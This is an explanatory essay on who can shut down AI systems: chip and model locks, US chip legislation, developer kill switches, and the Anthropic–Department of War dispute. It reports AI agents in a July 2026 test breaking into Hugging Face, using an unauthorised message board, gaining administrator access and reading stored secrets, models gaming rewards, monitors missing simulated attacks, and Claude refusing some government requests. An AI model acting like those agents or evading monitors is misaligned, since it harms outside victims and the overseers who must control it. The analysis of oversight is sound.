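Petrie suggests that several independent parties sign each licence, because a single lock-holder could have its key stolen or make a bad decision. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares locks on AI chips to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers behind California's shutdown recommendations, is a co-author.

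The number of signatures a licence needs affects both how hard the chips are to misuse and how easily they can be stopped. Suppose five parties hold keys. If a licence needs three signatures, a thief must steal three keys to run the chips without permission, and the chips stop only if three parties refuse to sign. If it needs four, the thief must steal four keys, but any two parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign or by being offline when their signatures are needed. If it needs all five, any one party can stop them.

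Better protection against stolen keys makes a false trigger more likely. This would be awkward in a treaty, because governments that distrust one another would probably insist on a veto, which would let each switch off the others' AI. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible lock-holders but leaves the choice to others.

### Locks on the model itself

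A chip lock stops everything on the chip, including work unrelated to the dangerous model. For this reason, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a complete shutdown too drastic for many threats and proposes hardware that slows AI work when necessary.

A lock on the model is more selective because it can stop the model without stopping other programs on the same chip. The developer can encrypt the weights before delivering them and release the decryption key only to a chip that passes attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Withholding the key prevents the model from starting again, but a model that is already running would continue until its next restart unless the key expired first. Such a scheme could give a developer some control over a copy on a customer's own network. Anthropic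 told the court it did not have this power over Claude at the Pentagon.

The weakness of a lock built into a model is that weights are easy to copy. If an attacker extracts the decrypted weights once, every later copy is free of the lock. Chips, by contrast, are expensive, and very few factories can make them. A developer might limit the damage by designing a model to run only on particular hardware, so a stolen copy would be of little use elsewhere. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives this idea its lowest readiness rating, meaning it lacks even a working prototype.

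In an authorised-use scheme, the developer builds in a lock by training the model to give good answers only when a request contains a secret key, and poor or useless ones otherwise. This needs no special chip, so in principle the lock could be included in openly published weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove the lock. Barnett and colleagues also give their lowest rating to methods that would prevent such retraining. Model locks are therefore most useful while the weights are secret, and do little to control open-weight models.

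### What exists today

Most of the techniques a chip lock would need are already in use, although the lock itself is not. Cloud companies suspend accounts every day. Data-centre chips verify their own firmware. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites and could indicate which country a chip is in.

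With these tracking tools, the owner monitors its own chips. No AI chip on the market is known to need a regulator's licence to keep running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls enforcement by the hardware itself "largely theoretical".

The theory has at least become more specific. Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published reports on governing AI through its chips in 2024. In a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues then proposed a general security system for AI chips (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). Its companion volume, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers the parts, including a "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work against agreed rules and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the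 chip from tampering. The system is "flexible" because the rules could change later without new hardware. For instance, a regulator could allow a chip to run a model but forbid it to train one. Such a lock would be much more useful than one that only turns the chip on and off, but also harder to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that mechanisms able to resist a determined adversary "may be difficult to design".

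### Nvidia, China and the H20

Nvidia designs many of the chips that advocates want to lock, and it came under pressure from two governments in 2025. In May, Reuters reported that Foster was preparing a bill to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In late July, China's Cyberspace Administration, which suspected that the H20 chip already allowed outside control, summoned the company and demanded documents on the alleged vulnerabilities, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. Washington had recently lifted its restrictions on exporting the H20.

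David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, responded on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's chips contained any of these and argued that they never should. He wrote that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because every machine with the chip would share the same weakness. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, in which researchers found serious flaws.

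The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. That chip existed to give the government access to private messages, whereas a licence check needs only a random number and a signature. Reber also attacks secret backdoors, but a lock required by law would not be secret. The list of machines at risk, which includes CT scanners, casino machines and game consoles, is broader than the main American bill, the draft Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the bill explicitly excludes consumer hardware and edge devices.

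But Reber is right about the shared weakness. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, multiple signatures and different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys are probably the most valuable because they limit how many hospitals one theft or mistake can affect, though they do not help if the lock-holder decides to stop every batch.

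Chip locks also have a commercial cost that better engineering will not remove. A Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia merely on suspicion that its chips contained them. If American law required a working lock, every foreign buyer would have to trust the US government not to use it in a trade dispute.

Advocates have answered the objections to tracking more fully than those to shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It accuses trade associations of setting an impossible condition by demanding proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology. The group also argues that reliable tracking would let American companies export more chips, because officials would worry less about smuggling.

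Foster adds that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. In March 2026, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements.

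All this strongly suggests that tracking is feasible, but Reber's main complaint is about remote shutdown. A hacker who breaks into a tracking system might learn where a hospital's chips are, but one who takes over a licensing system could turn them off.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has so far pursued chip tracking rather than shutdown. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among the cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case made the bill more urgent.

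Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version of the act. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a ping-based check or a periodic audit. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

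Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If Congress enacts those deadlines in December 2026, the requirements might not be in place until the end of 2030.

The Act would not create a chip lock in the meantime. CSIS reports that the draft prohibits any feature that could disable a chip's functions "without due process" and postpones intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The phrase "without due process" leaves room for a later rule that allows shutdown after a hearing. But only chips abroad would have to carry a security mechanism, so even then the requirement would not help stop a runaway system in an American data centre.

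The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The negotiated text appeared on 8 December and went to the House Rules Committee the next day (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

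Foster intends to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of the 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

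## The case for leaving the switch with the developer

Chip licences can take days to expire, and an official has to hear about a problem before ordering anyone to stop it. The developer of a hosted model can avoid both delays because its software can check output as the model generates it, and its engineers can cut off one session without affecting the others.

Suppose an agent that books appointments for a hospital starts opening the records of patients who have no appointments. The developer could end that agent's session, make the model refuse such requests or restore the previous version, while doctors kept using the model for summaries. An official would first need someone to report the problem, would then have to learn enough about the system to choose among these measures, and in a hurry might reasonably choose the broadest.

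Even if an official held the power, the developer's engineers would still have to carry out any order under H.R. 9917. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies that only use a model lack the technical means to build a stop function into it. Some have started asking for one in their contracts with AI suppliers.

This argument applies only to hosted models. It also depends on developers noticing trouble first and acting on it quickly, which they did not always do in 2026.

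### From promises to procedures

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. News reports called this a kill switch, though it was closer to a promise not to start than a way to shut down a running model. In December, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) wrote in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* that leading companies had voluntarily committed to build kill switches into their models. She also pointed to the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will respond to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, committed to halt training or even delete a model's weights if it could not meet certain safety and security standards.

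Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is following its framework. US Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI how it had classified the models in the July incident under its framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered.

The July incident led OpenAI to set out a much more specific procedure, which it published on 26 August. According to the technical report from OpenAI, it works like this:

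1. An AI monitor examines an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round a safeguard.
2. The system notifies staff, with a target of 30 minutes from the detection of something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

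There are therefore two 30-minute periods, and an agent could run for an hour after the monitor detected it without anyone missing a target.

OpenAI wants to remove the wait altogether for the worst cases. In a letter to Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, it wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar dates the letter to 31 August. OpenAI had already made the plan public in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. As an intermediate step, the company is working on a system that would fail closed, in the terms used for locks, by ending a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

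Automatic shutdown is faster but removes the human check on false triggers. That tradeoff makes more sense in a test, where a mistaken stop wastes some computing time, than in a hospital. The published procedure mainly covers OpenAI's own training and testing, and customers get other protections. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they can turn on a mode where a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user.

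In its own tests, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, whose staff still review the decision to stop a model beforehand, in automating that decision. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that when the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's staff therefore review the decision after the stop.

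Neither arrangement can stop an attack that the monitor misses. Axios reports that an earlier Anthropic monitoring system had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the company's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Newer monitors may well do better, but a developer's speed helps little if its monitor never detects half of the attacks.

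### The July 2026 incident as a test

OpenAI had every advantage cited in the argument for developer control. It had trained the models, was running them on its own systems and had designed the test, and it had also received several warnings.

| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July response did not learn how serious this was |
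| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken over an internal software service | It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems | The next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
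| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | It began stopping the tests that afternoon |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and reported it to law enforcement, all without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended. It already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not been running them on these tests.

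The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. At 14:43 they were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's cloud storage. If staff had treated the alert as severe and followed the new procedure, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents were reading those secrets.

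OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its current monitoring, which it believes would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the agents' behaviour and used that hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising it. The next incident may look different, as OpenAI accepts.

The 30-minute rule would also have helped less with the warning of 27 June. It requires people to stop when they are unsure, but the staff on duty that day were confident. They traced the alert to one of the company's own tests and wrongly concluded that the test could continue.

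Stopping the models completely took much longer than stopping the tests. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter dated 10 August that asked when OpenAI had "fully" stopped the agent, and the answer depends on what counts as stopping. By 20 July the company had blocked any new run of the test. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. Even the developer needed ten days to find and stop everything, on its own machines and with no one obstructing it.

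An outside official with a shutdown power would probably not have been faster. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report three days before OpenAI's alert, but did not know which company to call. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Whether that duty covers this incident is unsettled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), because OpenAI had never put the main model on the market. An official who could have required every large developer to check its logs on 16 July might have found the source sooner, but an official could have that power without also having the power to shut systems down.

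The developer's inside knowledge was most useful afterwards, when it helped OpenAI find two remedies. An official could have ordered the models off but would have had no means of discovering either one. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents had kept looking for ways to finish work that may have been impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task may be impossible. It also found that agents could become over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

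However, a developer can know its model well without knowing who is using it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from commercial developers, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, so a usage lock held by the developers triggered falsely during an emergency. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

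### When the developer judges its own case

The main objection to this arrangement is still the conflict of interest, because the developer decides whether to stop and has the most to lose from stopping. Casar points out that OpenAI's own security systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued after both.

Nothing in the published record shows that anyone at OpenAI kept the tests going for money, and the objection does not depend on such a motive. The company says the people responding did not understand what they were looking at, which fits the facts well enough. But staff who want a test's results are likely to accept an innocent explanation for an alert. An outsider with no stake in the results might have asked for a better explanation before letting the test resume on 7 July.

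Anthropic's record also supports the critics, because the company did not see trouble first in any useful sense. In a second letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July, two days after its rival OpenAI went public. The tests took place in another company's environment, and Anthropic admits that its monitoring had largely missed such tests.

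The developer also controls most of the evidence about its decisions. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. But Casar objects that they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period leaves out the first warnings in May and the five and a half hours on 19 July. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave Congress the logs it asked for. Blumenthal (2026), a senator from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify before a Senate subcommittee, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley.

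The developers' best reply is that they did stop without being ordered to, even though they lost time and work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had also acted before there was any public pressure. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

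These substantial pauses are evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But all of them interrupted research, and OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The summer's pauses therefore show that developers will delay their next model, but not how readily they would cut off a model that hospitals and banks were paying for.

Hawley would leave the switch with the developer but change the developer's incentives. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him telling the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." A developer that had to compensate companies like Hugging Face would have more reason to stop early. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has instead asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems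 without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Both developers also say they want binding rules. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, which would reduce the penalty for being the first to pause. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Those measures would address much of the complaint about secrecy, but none would let an outsider stop a model. An official who received an incident report on 27 June could have asked OpenAI why the test was still running, but would have had to rely on OpenAI to end it.

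## The case of operators who refuse outside control

Some operators want no outside control over their systems, because a developer that can stop its own model can also stop its customers' work. Their main argument is that whoever is responsible for the outcome should control the system. If a hospital's triage system refuses a request and a patient dies, the hospital has to answer to the family and the courts, so its staff should decide what the system does. A supplier that can restrict or stop the system has power over the outcome without having to answer for it.

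Armies make this argument most forcefully because they often can't pause an operation to look for a replacement. Some commanders once made it about permissive action links. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His department, which the administration renamed from the Department of Defense, had asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude.

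### The two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national-security customers and supplies through partner companies. The terms were fairly permissive, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

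Autonomous warfare here means Claude picking out a target, deciding that it meets the conditions for an attack and launching the weapon without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address".

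The department knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department had granted the limits by contract and now wanted to take them back, so it is not quite right to call them a veto that nobody granted.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause the law is the only limit, and the department's own lawyers decide what the law allows. Commanders would no longer have to know what each supplier had forbidden. Anthropic gave up most of its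 restrictions but kept two.

Two episodes made the department more suspicious. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

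The proposed phone call is the best evidence for Hegseth's accusation, because an officer who has to call a company for permission in the middle of an operation does not make the final decision. Anthropic may have meant the call as a concession, since it could lead to a use that the contract otherwise ruled out.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

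Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both announcements gave the military up to six months to switch suppliers.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." But that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. The department also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

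Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the newer one, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
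| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In court, the government retreated from the broadest part of Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary of the cases. They added that the designation under the older law would not even stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system.

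### Switching Claude off, or training it to refuse

The department combined two fears that need different remedies: that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and that it might train Claude to refuse military requests. Michael raised both in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, which contained the government's whole rationale. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model mid-battle, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might hide biases or back doors.

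The evidence that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-operation was very weak. Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls this the "one critical fact" against the charge of a veto. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic also cannot update a deployed Claude model and has to train a new one to replace it. The department and its cloud providers then test the replacement before they approve it. Claude Gov includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but the program cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

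The government did not explain how a back door would work. By August it had "backed away" from the claim, in the words of Rita Lin, the California judge. The same fear would be reasonable for a contractor that uses the commercial version of Claude over the internet, because Anthropic could easily cut off its access. An operator worried about a remote switch should insist on an isolated copy, which the department already had.

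A fixed copy can still refuse a request. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document of principles that it calls a constitution, and admits that it builds restrictions into the model. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

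An army also cannot keep using the same model forever. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The department would therefore have to trust Anthropic again with every new version.

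Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and done the damage in secret instead of arguing in public. This is a good answer to the accusation of malice, but a weaker one to the worry that Claude might refuse an order because Anthropic had openly trained it to be cautious. The department can test each version before using it, but no test covers everything that might happen in a war. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

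Other developers' models are black boxes too, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than theirs. The "all lawful uses" clause might have made a refusal a breach of contract, which could have helped the department's lawyers months later but not the officer whose request Claude had just refused. That officer would have needed a second model, already tested and ready to take over.

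The two contractual limits differ from both fears. Anthropic could not enforce them technically on the department's systems or see whether the department was obeying them, so they worked only as a promise. An operator that meant to keep its promises would still have felt bound by them, which is presumably why the department fought so hard over the limits.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation

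The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends largely on the verb "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, insert malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, gave these words their plain meanings, reading "manipulate" as to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task does both. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

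The majority then found enough evidence of a risk. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the argument over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use models that "remain trapped in amber". The ruling therefore depends much more on the fear that Claude would refuse tasks than on fear of a remote shutdown.

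The law also requires the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic could point to an obvious alternative, which was for the department to end the company's contracts under ordinary procurement rules. The majority replied that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It also excused the department for acting before hearing from Anthropic. The company had since received the evidence, responded and lost, so the majority concluded that an earlier chance to respond would not have changed anything.

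The majority's reasoning rested on deference on national security. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. This is a constitutional version of the operator's argument that the people who answer for the war should choose the tools.

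Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

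Her objection is hard to dismiss, because the majority's definition covers so much. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological or chemical weapons. Under the majority's reading, such training by any developer is manipulation that denies a function. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the developer was necessary for national security, but judges who defer heavily on that question would seldom stop him. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but its reading seems fair.

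### Why the California court disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the older law, Section 3252, which requires an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the designation was arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition.

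Lin did not believe that the department feared sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael was still negotiating the day after the determination. In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency reportedly started to deploy it. These actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was a hostile company that would sabotage its own software.

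The two courts contradict each other more directly on free speech. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memorandum supports her ruling, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit saw no such link. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the order of events. The department kept buying from Anthropic during the years the company campaigned for limits on AI, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

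That sequence explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, since that order did nothing to make the department's systems more reliable. Lin's explanation fits the order better.

Neither court questioned the department's right to choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. The department could therefore have had final control over its own tools by changing suppliers, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

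On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

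### Operators outside the United States

Foreign operators have to worry about the American government as well as the American supplier. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models was a clear example, but they had already seen something similar happen with office software.

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. That did not reassure the court enough, and in October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

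In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara turned to an Indian email provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Reuters reported that Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. No Indian or American law had required the suspension. Microsoft, an American supplier, was applying EU rules to an operator in India.

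In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to contest in court any government order to suspend their cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These promises have some value, but Microsoft may still lose in court and would then have to obey the order.

The remedies that the court and Nayara chose also exist for AI, though each protects against something different. A European hospital that ran an isolated copy of an American model on local machines would be safe from a sudden cutoff, but it could still lose access to the next version. A second supplier helps only if the same government cannot stop both, so using two American developers would offer little protection against an American order.

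An open-weight model gives the most independence, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital has to pay for its own chips and for people who can run them, and it still has to trust whoever trained the model. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used when hosted models refused to analyse the July attack, comes from a Chinese developer. An operator that switches to such a model escapes an American shutdown, but it has the same reason as the Department of War to wonder what the model was trained to refuse.

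### Who checks the operator

An operator that refuses every outside limit also removes a check on its own misuse of the system. The responsibility argument is strongest when the operator suffers from its own mistakes, as an army does when its equipment fails in battle. Mass surveillance is different, because it harms people who are not party to the contract and may never learn that the operator has used the system on them.

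"All lawful uses" also gives these people less protection than it might seem to. An agency may lawfully hold far more messages and location records than its staff could read. That limit protects most people's privacy in practice, and a model that reads everything removes it without anyone changing the law. An agency that interprets the law for itself, often in secret, is unlikely to correct the problem on its own.

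The department's defenders can reasonably answer that a private company is an odd choice of guardian. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president, and Anthropic could change its terms at any time. Its limits were also a weak check, since the company could not see what the department did with Claude and other suppliers would accept the department's terms. These objections support having Congress write the limits and someone independent enforce them, rather than having no limits. Until then, a supplier's refusal at least forces the operator to explain in public why it wants the restriction removed.

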